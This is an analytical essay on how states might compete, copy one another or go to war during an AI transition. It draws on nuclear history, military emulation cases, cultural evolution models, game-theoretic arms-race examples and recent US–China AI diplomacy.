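Strategists worry about a lead of a few months because it could grow quickly. Suppose two states have equally capable AI, capability doubles every four months, and one state automates its AI research six months before the other. With a tenfold speedup, the leader makes five years of progress in those six months, or 15 doublings, while its rival makes one and a half. By the time the rival automates too, the leader's systems are more than 10,000 times as capable as the rival's. This is an extreme case because it assumes that the speedup arrives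 all at once and that neither chips nor experiments slow the leader down.

The only direct evidence suggests a much smaller effect so far. A company that spent six months at the pace METR measured at Anthropic, 1.9 times the old rate, would end up a little over five months ahead of a rival that had not sped up. Other developers are also using AI in their research, so the actual lead over them is probably smaller.

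A state with a large lead in AI would then have to overcome its rivals' nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reviews how this might happen. AI might locate an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or help build an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could defeat such methods, and that even superintelligent AI would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. Others expect spies to make any advantage short-lived.

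Fearon's doubt is persuasive for at least the first years of a lead, because a disarming attack has to succeed almost completely. If it destroyed 99 per cent of a rival's 600 warheads, six would be left. The attacker could not rehearse the attack in full and would have to trust its AI's prediction that the attack would work. As Rendall and colleagues point out, nobody can count AI capability the way they count planes or missiles, and current ways of assessing it are often wrong. A state might therefore have a decisive advantage without being confident enough to use it.

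Still, nobody knows what very advanced AI could invent. Rendall and colleagues compare people speculating about whether it could defeat a nuclear deterrent to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This uncertainty is a good reason not to rule out a decisive lead, but we can't infer from it how likely one is or how soon it could come.

### Whether fast growth favours reckless states

If growth did select among states during the transition, it might favour the wrong qualities. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some technologies will bring both fast growth and serious danger, so the countries that take the most shortcuts on safety may get ahead. Countries with few environmental rules, or no legal protections for any digital minds that come to exist, could also outpace more careful ones. They call this "a selection effect which favours the least morally conscientious actors". They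 distinguish it from a race to the bottom, in which careful states lower their own standards to keep up.

The strength of this effect depends on how much caution slows growth. Suppose a reckless state grows by 30 per cent a year and a careful one, which starts at the same size, grows by 25 per cent. After ten years the reckless state has about 60 per cent of their combined output. If the careful state grows by only 15 per cent a year, the reckless state's share is 77 per cent. Careful states would therefore keep a good deal of influence at the end of a ten-year transition if caution slowed their growth only modestly.

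Recklessness can also harm a state in ways that its growth rate does not show. A state that skips safety tests may lose control of its AI or suffer a disaster at home. Rendall observes that traits which raise a state's influence in the short run can reduce it later. Extreme nationalism helped Germany and Japan mobilise their resources in the 1930s, but it also united other countries against them, and they were defeated in a world war. That took about a decade. In a fast AI transition, a reckless state might gain a permanent advantage before other countries had time to react.

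Rendall also gives a reason to doubt that restraint is always a disadvantage in competition. Worker-managed firms do not maximise profit, but many survive for decades alongside firms that do. One explanation is that workers who share in the earnings try harder and need less supervision. He thinks democracies had a similar advantage in the Cold War, when their greater productivity made up for weaker efforts to expand their influence. But this advantage comes from people's motivation and knowledge, so a state would gain much less from its citizens' willingness to contribute if AI did most of the work.

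### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union did not test one until August 1949. For four years the United States alone had the most destructive weapon ever made, and it also had the world's strongest economy. It did not use its nuclear monopoly to eliminate any rival after Japan's surrender.

It did not even stop the Soviet Union from expanding its influence. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and that June the Soviet Union blocked the roads and railways to West Berlin. The United States moved bombers to Britain but broke the blockade by flying in food and coal. Meanwhile, Chinese communists were winning their civil war against a government the United States had supported.

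Some people wanted to use the US nuclear monopoly while it lasted. Hendrycks and colleagues note that even Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. The US government did not try this partly because it might have failed. It had a few dozen bombs at most in 1947 and roughly 200 in 1949, and its bombers would have had to get through Soviet defences. The Red Army could have responded by occupying much of western Europe. American leaders also had little support for another great war, and few of them wanted to govern Russia.

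The American nuclear monopoly shows that sole possession of a new weapon need not be a decisive advantage, and that a government may decline to use whatever advantage it has. But it is only one case, and a lead in AI could be more decisive or less. An atomic bomb can't build factories or design better versions of itself, whereas AI might do both and so widen the leader's advantage every month. On the other hand, China and Russia now have nuclear weapons to deter an attack, which the Soviet Union lacked before 1949.

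### Invention, diffusion and rank

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that when a technology has uses across the whole economy, as machine tools, electricity and computers do, the country that spreads it most widely through its economy gains the most. He argues that this spread takes decades, and that people pay too much attention to which country invents a technology or dominates a new industry.

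Ding tests the theory on three industrial revolutions. In the first, Britain had no clear lead in science over France, but it had more mechanics who could install and adapt machinery in many trades. In the second, Germany excelled in chemistry and other advanced industries, yet the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy. American colleges and firms had trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers, who spread machine-based production from one industry to the next. In the third, Japan took over much of the world's production of consumer electronics and memory chips in the 1980s, and many Americans expected its economy to overtake theirs. It never did, which Ding attributes to the United States having more computer scientists and software engineers, who brought computers into the rest of its economy.

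Three cases are too few to show whether the theory is right, and each country differed from its rivals in many ways besides engineering education. The theory is still a serious problem for claims about first-mover advantage, because the early leader in the most advanced industries did not come out ahead in the second or third case. It is less of a problem for claims about unequal growth, because it suggests which states will grow faster but not how much faster. The states that lost rank, such as Britain after the 1870s, also survived.

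Early data show that AI use differs widely between countries. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) finds that people in Singapore use Anthropic's AI model Claude 4.6 times as much as the country's population would predict, and Canadians 2.9 times as much. Use rises strongly with national income, so the report suggests that AI could widen the gap between rich and poor countries, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did. The report covers only Anthropic's products, which the company does not offer in China. Singapore's high use fits Ding's theory, since a small country that builds few leading models may still gain a great deal from using them.

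An early lead may also stop mattering when the technology changes. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) simulates the US and Chinese economies. In the simulation, the United States stays ahead while AI helps people do their work, but China gains ground once AI agents produce goods and services independently, because output then depends more on how many agents a country has and how quickly they improve. This result depends on assumptions about how quickly China can add and improve agents.

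Ding's argument would weaken if AI could supply the skills needed to adopt it. In his cases, adoption depended on trained people, who were scarce. An AI system that could do an engineer's job might provide that skill wherever there were chips to run it. Adoption might then take years instead of decades, but it might be just as fast in other countries as in the leading one, which would make the leader's rank no safer.

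### The threat of sabotage

Rivals may act before they know whether a lead will become decisive. Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to threaten sabotage against any state that makes a bid for dominance, and call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The name refers to mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return.

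They describe a ladder of possible attacks. A state would begin by spying on a rival's AI project. It could then secretly sabotage the project by bribing an employee or corrupting training data so that the finished system performs badly. Open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply would come next, and missile strikes would be near the top of the ladder. Hiding a project from these attacks would be hard, because they estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and spies and hackers could still reach it.

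If this is right, any state seeking a decisive lead would have to expect rivals to disable its project first, which would support step 3. Rendall and colleagues see several reasons why the threat might fail. Governments may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late. It is unclear whether cyberattacks would work. Both leading countries have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over apparently harmless research. But they add that a government might take that risk if it saw that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself, much as the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis.

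Sabotage also offers little protection to most countries, because only a few states could damage a superpower's AI programme and survive the retaliation. Those few might restrain one another while each pulled far ahead of everyone else.

The threat may work poorly against unequal growth in particular. Rivals would have an obvious reason to act against a secret project to build a superweapon, but they might not have one against an economy that grows by 30 per cent a year and sells useful products abroad, because every step would look like ordinary business and many foreigners would profit from it. As Forethought points out, a country could outgrow the others without acting aggressively or breaking any international norm. Its rivals would have to decide at what share of world output they felt threatened, and they might disagree for years.

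### Conquest or dependence

A state with a decisive lead would not necessarily conquer anyone. Governing a foreign population is expensive, and a state whose AI did most of the work would gain little from more workers. It might want minerals, sites for power stations or an end to rival AI programmes, but it could probably get these by threats or payment. The norm against conquest, if it survived, would give the state another reason to leave borders alone.

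Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of superiority. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could neutralise its rivals' nuclear weapons and then treat those rivals however it liked. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its rivals by other means, such as cyberattacks that shut down their infrastructure, but their nuclear weapons would still protect them from outright destruction. Subnuclear dominance seems easier to reach, and it lends itself more to pressuring rivals and making them dependent than to conquering them.

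Foreign powers have controlled other countries' governments without annexing them. Britain occupied Egypt in 1882 and controlled its government for decades while the country officially remained part of the Ottoman Empire. After 1945, Poland and Hungary kept their flags, armies and borders, but the Soviet Union decided which party governed them. An AI-dependent state could be in a similar position without an occupying army. If its tax office, hospitals and air defences ran on another country's AI, the supplier could win most disputes by threatening to switch the systems off.

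Records of state death would probably not show this change. A government that kept its embassies but cleared every important decision with its supplier would still formally control its foreign policy, so its state would count as surviving. The death rate could stay at 0.001 a year even if most states lost their independence in practice.

Counting states and weighting them by economic output can give opposite results. Suppose one AI-run state starts with a quarter of world output and grows by 30 per cent a year, while the other 194 states grow by 3 per cent. After about 14 years, the AI-run state produces 90 per cent of world output. The other states all still exist and are about 50 per cent richer than when they started. AI-run states still make up only about half a per cent of all states.

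The leader would largely determine what happened inside the 194 weaker states. If it did not care how they governed themselves, some could go on relying on their own taxpayers, soldiers and officials for a long time. But it might require them to run their administration on its AI, either for profit or to monitor them. Their form of state would then change within a few years without any of them being eliminated.

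## How fast states can copy one another

A state that falls behind can copy the leader. Copying can spread a form of state much faster than elimination can, because nobody has to conquer the lagging state or set up a new government there, and many governments can learn from the same success at once. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) note in *Rapid cultural adaptation can facilitate the evolution of large-scale cooperation* that new norms and practices often spread through a whole population in less than a generation. Elimination among New Guinea clans would take centuries to spread a practice that widely.

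### Imitation between neighbouring groups

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson proposed the best-known model of this process in *Group Beneficial Norms Can Spread Rapidly in a Structured Population* (2002). It concerns people in neighbouring groups, not governments. Collins (2012), in *Boyd and Richerson's group selection*, describes one of their examples, in which some people drink because they give too little weight to the long-term harm. Puritans discourage drinking by disapproving of it, so a puritan group has fewer drinkers and is better off overall than a tolerant one. Puritans and tolerant people irritate each other, so each group settles on one norm. A tolerant group can stay tolerant indefinitely, although its members would be better off if they all became puritans.

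A teaching version of the model, in the Cultural Evolution Society's *Unit 5*, shows how a better norm can escape from the group that first has it:

1. Everyone follows norm 1 or norm 2 and deals only with members of their own group. Two people who both follow norm 2 get 1 point each, and two who both follow norm 1 get 3. If they differ, the follower of norm 1 gets half a point and the other gets 2.
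2. Within one group, followers of norm 1 do better than the rest only if they make up more than a third of the group. Below that share the norm dies out, however good it would be for everyone.
3. After each round, people look at one other person and usually copy anyone who is doing better. Occasionally the person they look at belongs to the other group.
4. Suppose nearly everyone in the other group follows norm 1 and has about 3 points. A follower of norm 2 with about 1 point who looks there will switch almost nine times in ten.
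5. Converts do badly at home while they are few, and some switch back. The norm takes over if new converts arrive fast enough to push it past one third.

In the simulation, 60 per cent of one group and 10 per cent of the other start with norm 1. If 1 per cent of observations cross the boundary between the groups, norm 1 never spreads to the second group, but at 2 per cent it takes over. The payoffs imply a threshold slightly above 2 per cent for very large groups, so chance probably helped the norm spread at 2 per cent. A small amount of contact can therefore be enough for a norm to spread between groups without either group dying out.

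The result holds only if each norm sustains itself once it is common, people prefer to copy those who do well, and they see some outsiders. Copying also has to be strong compared with the mixing between groups. Laurent Lehmann and several co-authors disputed this last condition. In their models culture can make cooperation harder to evolve, but Boyd and colleagues reply that those models assume very weak copying or complete mixing.

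In a simulation of 500 groups of 100 people, half the groups started with each norm. When people only slightly preferred to copy the successful, the groups grew alike until about a fifth of the variation lay between them, compared with about four-fifths when the preference was strong. If groups grow alike, no distinctly successful group is left to copy.

States could copy one another faster than these groups do, because a government can order a whole army to change at once and so skip the stage at which converts do badly. A government that reforms only part of the state, though, may get stuck at that stage. For example, a tax office that runs on AI gains little if the courts and the land registry still send it paper documents.

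Collins objects to calling the process group selection because the norm also spreads inside the new group, which suggests that individuals gain from it. Smith likewise treats copying as a form of decision-making and distinguishes it from one group replacing another. Both points support treating emulation and elimination as separate processes. In the model, emulation works without elimination as long as people can see who is doing well and what those people do differently.

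It is often hard for a state to see what makes a rival effective. *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* gives the example of groups of lobster fishers. A group can see the antennas on a rival's boats and copy its use of radio. It cannot see a rival's good system of bookkeeping, which might spread only because groups without one tend to fail. Much of what makes a state effective is closer to bookkeeping, so it is more likely to spread through the failure of states that lack it than through copying.

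### Three armed forces that copied a rival

Armed forces provide the best-dated cases, because a battle or a new ship gives a clear starting point.

| What the state copied | What prompted it | First working copy | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prussia: France's mass army | Defeat at Jena and Auerstedt, October 1806 | Campaign of 1813 | about 7 years |
| Japan: Prussia's army organisation | Prussia's defeat of France, 1870–71 | Victory over China, 1894–95 | about 24 years |
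| Germany: the all-big-gun battleship | HMS *Dreadnought* in service, December 1906 | SMS *Nassau* in service, October 1909 | just under 3 years |

Napoleon beat the main Prussian armies in two battles on the same day in 1806, and the peace of July 1807 cost Prussia about half its territory and population. The king appointed a reform commission under Gerhard von Scharnhorst that month. The commission opened the officer corps to commoners and restricted corporal punishment, while civilian reformers began to abolish serfdom. France limited the Prussian army to 42,000 men in 1808. When Prussia turned against Napoleon in early 1813, it called up most able-bodied men and had roughly 280,000 soldiers by August. That army helped defeat him at Leipzig in October.

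Prussia raised a mass army seven years after its own defeat, and about twenty years after France first did so in 1793. Prussia had fought the French mass armies until 1795 and seen them succeed, but its government reorganised the army only after that later defeat, which nearly destroyed the state.

Japan's new government introduced conscription in 1873, at first with French advisers. The conscripts put down a samurai rebellion in 1877, so Japan had a useful conscript army within four years. By then Prussia had beaten France, and Japanese officers increasingly looked to Germany. Japan created a general staff on German lines in 1878, hired the Prussian officer Jakob Meckel to teach at its staff college in 1885, and reorganised the army into divisions in 1888. The army did not defeat another state until 1894–95.

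The Japanese navy learned mainly from Britain in the same years. In Boyd and Richerson's model, groups can likewise combine beneficial norms that arose in different places. Conquest is less flexible, because a conqueror usually brings its own army, taxes and law together.

Germany copied *Dreadnought* in three years, faster than Prussia or Japan reformed its army, partly because it already had large shipyards and steelworks and its designers were already considering bigger guns. *Dreadnought* had not yet fought, but its improvements in speed and firepower were obvious. The first copy, *Nassau*, still had older piston engines, and Germany's first turbine-driven battleship entered service in 1912. The new ships were also too big for the Kiel Canal, which Germany did not finish widening until 1914. Britain kept building too, and had about three dreadnoughts for every two German ones when war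 began.

### Copying a weapon and copying the organisation behind it

The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States, which is closer to the German lag than to the Japanese one. Weapons are usually quicker to copy than the organisations that use them. The political scientist Michael Horowitz argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that a military innovation spreads more slowly the more it costs per unit and the more an organisation has to change to use it.

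Aircraft carriers are expensive and require a navy to change how it is organized. Britain built the first ones, and Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941 showed what several carriers could do together. Very few navies have matched that ability, which also requires trained pilots, escort ships and commanders willing to give battleships a smaller role. Suicide bombing is cheap, but Horowitz finds that long-established armed groups often did not adopt it, because it conflicted with how they already recruited and fought.

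Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that weapons have become harder to copy. Germany could apply general industrial skills to building a dreadnought. A modern fighter has far more parts that have to work together, and much of the knowledge needed to build one is in the heads of people who have spent years on similar projects. The American F-22 entered service in 2005. Despite extensive espionage, China did not field its J-20 until about 2017, a lag four times as long as Germany's with the dreadnought. The J-20 also used Russian engines at first.

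Anyone with the file can copy a trained AI model exactly, so the Gillis' objection hardly applies to it. The objection does apply to advanced chips, which are at least as hard to make as a jet engine. Horowitz's argument applies to everything a state has to change before it can rely on the model. Richerson and colleagues make a similar point about democracy, whose success attracted imitators all over the world. Its slow growth in places from Germany to sub-Saharan Africa shows that adopting a constitution does not by itself create institutions people trust. Where democracy did become established outside culturally European countries, as in India and Japan, people had adapted it to local conditions.

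### How quickly AI developers copy one another

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about four months behind closed ones. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, put two Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind the leading models on cyber tasks.

These lags are much shorter than any of the military ones, but they measure how soon another developer releases a comparable product. Companies can use their best models internally before releasing them, so the real lag may be longer. A follower may also match the leader on tests but do worse on other work, and the Institute's figure covers only one field. Some followers train their models partly on the output of better ones, so a leader could slow them down by restricting access. The figures also don't account for how many copies of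 a model each country has enough chips to run.

For many states the lag in building models hardly matters, because they can download one or rent access to one. Their delay comes from deciding how to use a model, checking that it works, changing the law and reorganising staff. Suppose a government gets a comparable model after six months, then takes seven years to rebuild its tax administration around it, as long as Prussia took to rebuild its army. Getting the model immediately would still leave a delay of seven years. No one has yet measured how long a state takes to copy another state's use of AI, because no state runs mainly on AI.

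The elimination formula can show how different lags would change the mix of states. If each A-state attracts one imitator per lag while imitators are easy to find, the ratio of A-states to B-states doubles once per lag.

| Time for one A-state to attract one imitator | Years from one state in 195 to 10% | Years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months, similar to the lag between AI models | 2 | 3 |
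| 3 years, Germany's dreadnoughts | 13 | 19 |
| 7 years, Prussia's army | 31 | 44 |
| 24 years, Japan's army | 106 | 152 |
| No copying, elimination at the modern death rate | 3,100 | 4,400 |

Even at Prussia's pace, copying is about a hundred times as fast as elimination. It would still take 75 years to spread from one state to 90 per cent of states, which is too long for any transition that forecasters describe. But the assumption of one imitator per lag may be too cautious. If every government began to copy the first AI-run state on the same day and each needed seven years, they would all finish in seven years. The speed of emulation therefore depends as much on how many governments one example convinces as on how long each takes to reorganise.

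### Sharman's objection

In *Empires of the Weak* (2019), Jason Sharman argues against the view that better armies explain European expansion between 1500 and 1800. That view assumes that war either taught rulers which methods worked or removed those who did not learn. Sharman doubts that states learn well enough from war to improve, because he thinks such learning needs five conditions that war rarely provides.

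- Feedback has to be frequent. A manufacturer sees sales figures every month, but a general may fight one major war in a career.
- The environment has to change slowly, or the lesson will be out of date before anyone can use it.
- Causes have to be clear. A victory may be due to better drill, but also to allies, disease, geography or luck.
- Incentives have to be strong. A ruler may care more about rivals at court than about the quality of the army.
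- Those who learn the lesson have to be able to carry out reform.

The Ottoman Empire shows how the last condition can fail. Sultan Selim III began building a European-style army in the 1790s, but the Janissaries, an older corps with privileges to protect, helped overthrow him in 1807. By the time his cousin Mahmud II destroyed the corps in 1826, the government had known for more than thirty years what it wanted to copy.

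Sharman adds that we can assume states learn well only where elimination is common. Many firms draw the wrong lessons, but those firms tend to close, so the rest look competent. Suppose half of a population learns well and half badly, and only bad learners die. If the bad learners are firms that die at a rate of 0.1 a year, good learners make up more than 99 per cent of the survivors after fifty years. If they are states that die at a rate of 0.001 a year, good learners make up 51 per cent. On this argument, emulation cannot replace elimination when elimination is slow, because emulation stays accurate only if bad learners are eliminated.

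This objection is serious, but weaker than it seems. States suffer losses short of death, and losing half its territory was enough to make Prussia's government learn. Governments and ministers also lose office far more often than states disappear, so they have a reason to avoid obvious failure. And some improvements are so visible that even a poor learner can recognise them. Germany could see that *Dreadnought* had ten heavy guns and older battleships had four, whether or not weak navies regularly destroyed states. Sharman's claim is most convincing for practices like the lobster fishers' bookkeeping, where outsiders cannot tell what made the difference.

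### Whether an AI transition meets the conditions

Of the factors that affect how fast states can copy one another, AI does best on feedback. Developers get test results within days, and companies that use AI see their costs every quarter. Government departments could measure how long claims take or how much tax they collect, and Ukraine's army gets daily evidence about drones from the war. But these results may not measure the right thing. Naam found that benchmarks greatly exaggerate how long a task AI can do at work, so a ministry that relied on benchmarks alone would quickly reach the wrong conclusions.

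The condition that the environment changes slowly clearly fails. Napoleon's army fought in 1813 much as it had in 1806, so Prussia's lessons from seven years earlier were still useful. If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubled every four months, it would grow by a factor of about two million in seven years. Even if progress were far slower, a government that copied how a rival divided work between officials and software would finish with an arrangement designed for obsolete systems.

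Good data, enough electricity and a quick way to replace old software will probably be useful whatever the next AI system can do, so a government that copies these from the leader may gain even when the details are out of date. The rule that a person must approve every decision is less likely to stay useful. It may be sensible with one generation of systems and burdensome with the next, or a state may drop it just before a generation that needs it.

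The effects of AI will be clear for small tasks but hard to identify for whole states. A tax authority can give AI to a random half of its offices and compare them with the rest, but nobody can run that experiment on countries. If the United States or China pulls ahead, other governments will not know how much of the lead came from AI-run administration, and they may have only two or three examples to learn from.

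Fast copying is riskier when the benefits of adopting AI appear before the harm. Lower costs show up in the first year, while the harm may take decades, for example if officials lose the skills to take over when systems fail, or if a government stops listening to citizens it no longer needs. Suppose the savings appear after one year and the harm after fifteen. If other states copy with a lag of three years, several rounds of copying will be over before anyone has seen the full result. Slower copying would give states more time to see the first adopters' failures before following them.

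Governments have strong incentives to copy one another, but they may copy reforms that do not strengthen the state. A ruler who sees a neighbour automate its police may do the same because it makes a coup or an uprising less likely, even if it makes the country no richer or better defended. Kulveit and colleagues' concern about states that no longer need their citizens could therefore be borne out even if governments learn only what keeps them in power. Officials have an incentive to resist automation, since many of them would lose their jobs, and they often control the information that ministers use to judge whether a reform worked.

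AI could make reform easier by supplying skills a poor country lacks and by doing the work of officials who refuse to cooperate. Selim III had no such substitute for the Janissaries. But a government that depends on a foreign company for its models may be able to reform only on that company's terms, and a government without enough chips or electricity cannot copy the leading state.

Together, these conditions make fast copying more likely than accurate copying. Governments will see many signs of other states' success, have reasons to act on them, and have better tools for reorganising than earlier governments had. But they will have much less evidence about which parts of another state's system produced its success, and little time to wait for more.

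### Copying what looks legitimate

Sharman proposes instead that states copy what a modern, respectable state is supposed to have, whether or not it works. The Irish army is an example. Irish guerrillas had fought Britain to a truce in 1921, but the new state built a small conventional army modelled on Britain's, even though it could not afford to equip it properly. Theo Farrell attributes this choice to the officers' beliefs about what a professional army looked like.

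Richerson and colleagues list several rules of thumb that people use when they cannot easily judge a practice for themselves, including copying the prestigious and copying the majority. *Designing cultural multilevel selection research for sustainability science* (Kline, Waring and Salerno, 2017) notes that practices spread more readily when they are easy to see and learn, and that some spread without benefiting those who adopt them. It gives the example of companies that put "natural" or "sustainable" on their labels because competitors do. The label is much easier to copy than a sustainable way of producing coffee. The Cultural Evolution Society uses "cargo cults" to show what can happen when people see success but not its cause. After the Second World War, some Pacific islanders built wooden control towers and drilled like soldiers, hoping to attract the wealth they had seen American forces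 bring.

Governments already copy one another's AI policies. Canada published a national AI strategy in 2017, and dozens of countries had one within a few years, long before anyone could tell whether Canada's had worked. In 2025 Albania gave the title of minister to an AI system called Diella, which was supposed to oversee public procurement. If such titles became fashionable, many states could appear to be run by AI while human officials did the same work as before. Counting the states with AI ministers would then greatly exaggerate how much government had changed.

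States can also copy restraint because it looks legitimate. Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, and a year later an international network of these institutes had ten members, though no state had become visibly stronger or safer by having one. If the most admired states insist that people rather than AI command their armies and judge their citizens, others may copy that too, even if it slows their growth. But fashions can change quickly. By mid-2025, Britain and the United States had both removed "safety" from their institutes' names.

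## How states act on competition they only expect

A state acting in anticipation moves before any rival has succeeded, so it has no success to copy. The American atomic bomb programme began this way. In August 1939 Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build such a weapon, and fear of a German bomb drove the programme for most of the war. By 1942 Germany's army had given up on building a bomb quickly, but the Allies did not learn this until late 1944, when American investigators read captured papers in Strasbourg. The Soviet bomb of 1949 was closer to emulation, because Soviet leaders had already seen the weapon work and their spies had obtained the design.

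### How much a government will pay to avoid ruin

Suppose a government cares only about avoiding ruin. It should adopt a new form of state if

c < Δp × L

where c is the cost of adopting, L is what ruin would cost, and Δp is how much the government believes adoption would lower its chance of ruin. The rule depends on what the government believes, so two governments facing the same danger can reach opposite decisions.

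At the modern rate of state death, a state has about a 1 per cent chance of disappearing within ten years. Suppose that automating the army and administration would remove this risk, and that the government values the state's survival at twenty years of national income. It should then be willing to pay up to a fifth of one year's income, or 2 per cent of income a year for ten years, which resembles a peacetime defence budget. If it believes the risk is 10 per cent, it should be willing to pay up to 20 per cent of income a year, which resembles a wartime defence budget.

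Automation can also create new dangers. Suppose automating an army would remove the risk of ruin from outside, but would itself have a 2 per cent chance of causing a ruinous disaster during the decade. A government that estimates the outside risk at 10 per cent will expect automation to cut its total risk to 2 per cent. If the outside risk is really 1 per cent, automation doubles the total risk and is a mistake even if it costs nothing.

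Experience does little to correct a government's mistaken belief about the risk that competition will destroy its state. A state with a 10 per cent risk of destruction over a decade survives nine times in ten, and one with a 1 per cent risk survives 99 times in a hundred. Someone who initially thought the two risks equally likely should be 48 per cent confident in the higher one after the state survives, and 38 per cent confident if five states in the same position all survive. The record of all 195 states would be more informative, since a 10 per cent risk for each would mean about twenty deaths in ten years instead of two. But governments usually fear something specific to their own position, such as a hostile neighbour with better technology, and few other states share that position. Even good evidence would arrive only after the government had spent money on automation and dismissed soldiers.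 A government that automated and survived could also credit automation for its survival.

A state may reasonably believe it faces a 10 per cent chance of ruin if "ruin" includes losing rank or territory, since states suffer these losses far more often than they cease to exist. But it is a mistake to treat a likely loss of rank as a likely end of the state, because the two justify very different sacrifices.

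### Races that fulfil their own forecasts

In a race, one government's fear can create the danger the other fears. Suppose neither Arden nor Boral has automated its army yet. The table gives Boral's expected loss over ten years, including what it pays for automation. One unit is as bad as a 1 per cent chance of ruin, and Arden faces the same losses with the names reversed.

| | Arden keeps people in charge | Arden automates |
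|---|---|---|
| Boral keeps people in charge | 1 | 10 |
| Boral automates | 3 | 5 |

Both countries do best if neither automates. But Boral will automate if it thinks there is more than a 29 per cent chance that Arden will. At 30 per cent, for example, Boral's expected loss is 3.7 if it keeps people in charge and 3.6 if it automates. If Arden reasons the same way, both automate and both lose 5. Each can then point to the other's automated army as proof that it was right to worry, though neither would have automated if they had trusted each other slightly more.

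Now suppose that a country that automated alone could force its neighbour to give up a disputed province, making its own loss 0 instead of 3. Boral then does better by automating, regardless of what it expects Arden to do. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side gains by breaking a bargain that would benefit both. Reassurance would not help, because if Boral were certain that Arden would hold back, it would take advantage of that. Much of the disagreement about whether states can avoid an AI race is about which of these two situations they are in.

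The "missile gap" of the late 1950s shows how a mistaken forecast can help start an arms race. American analysts expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years. Satellite photographs showed in 1961 that it had very few, and later accounts put the number at four. By then the United States had begun a large expansion, which gave it about a thousand land-based long-range missiles by 1967. The Soviet Union responded with a bigger programme, partly because of its humiliation in the Cuban missile crisis, and had more of these missiles than the United States by about 1970.

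### Attacking before the balance shifts

A government that expects to fall behind can also attack while it is still strong. James Fearon explained in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why bargaining may fail to prevent this. War destroys lives and wealth, so there is usually some settlement both sides would prefer to fighting. But if one side is about to become stronger, it cannot credibly promise to keep to the settlement afterwards.

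Suppose two states, Arden and Boral, will divide 100 units of revenue a year for twenty years. If they fight now, each has an even chance of winning all of it, and the war costs each side 100 units. Fighting now is therefore worth 900 units to Boral. Next year Arden's AI will cut Boral's chance of winning to 20 per cent. Fighting would then be worth only 280 units to Boral, so Arden would have little reason to leave it more than that. Even if Arden gave Boral all of this year's revenue, Boral could count on only about 380 units from keeping the peace, so it attacks now.

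Both would have preferred a deal that gave Boral 47 units a year, because Boral would get 940 in total and Arden 1,060, compared with 900 each from war. The deal fails because Arden would gain by breaking it a year later. Boral would keep the peace if it expected war to cost more than 900 units, or nine years of the revenue in dispute. Nuclear weapons plausibly raise the cost of war above any such limit, which is one reason to expect sabotage rather than invasion between the United States and China. Pairs of countries without nuclear weapons lack that protection.

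Fearon's reasoning depends on an expected shift in power, which nobody can observe before it happens. In the spring of 1914 Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, told the foreign minister that Russia would finish rearming in two or three years and that Germany should fight before then. Historians disagree about how much this fear contributed to the war. Nobody can check Moltke's forecast, because the war destroyed imperial Russia. The 2003 invasion of Iraq is a clearer case of error. The United States and its allies cited weapons of mass destruction and the danger that Iraq might use them or pass them on, but inspectors later found no stockpiles.

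Expected competition can also eliminate states by causing preventive wars. The First World War broke up Austria-Hungary and the Ottoman Empire, so if fear of losing ground helped cause the war, it also helped eliminate those states. A war over AI could likewise raise the rate at which states are eliminated before any state is run mainly by AI. But it would be a poor test of AI-run government, because it would eliminate states whose rivals feared their future strength or states in the path of the fighting.

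### What the United States and China have said and done

American officials have often justified fast AI development by pointing to what China might do. The Trump administration titled its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. Two months earlier, the journalist Ross Douthat had asked Vice President JD Vance whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause and Americans could then find themselves under Chinese-run AI. He was responding almost entirely to something he expected, since American companies had the leading models and no country had yet used AI to dominate another.

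Chinese officials speak less about losing. The State Council gave growth and productivity as the main reasons for its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, which set targets of more than 70 per cent uptake for AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. Abroad, Chinese diplomats present AI as a shared good. In Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026), the foreign minister, Wang Yi, calls for globally applicable rules and for AI to remain under human control. *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (曾, 2026) reports that the foreign ministry objected to closed and exclusive groups when a journalist asked about an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains. Such appeals may be sincere, but they also serve China's interest in looser American export controls.

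Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an official dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said one aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. During Xi's visit to Washington in September, the two governments agreed on another round of talks in November and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

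China and the United States do not agree on how many rounds of AI talks they have held. China's commerce ministry counts talks held during trade negotiations in September as the first dialogue, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The United States described the November round as the first, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

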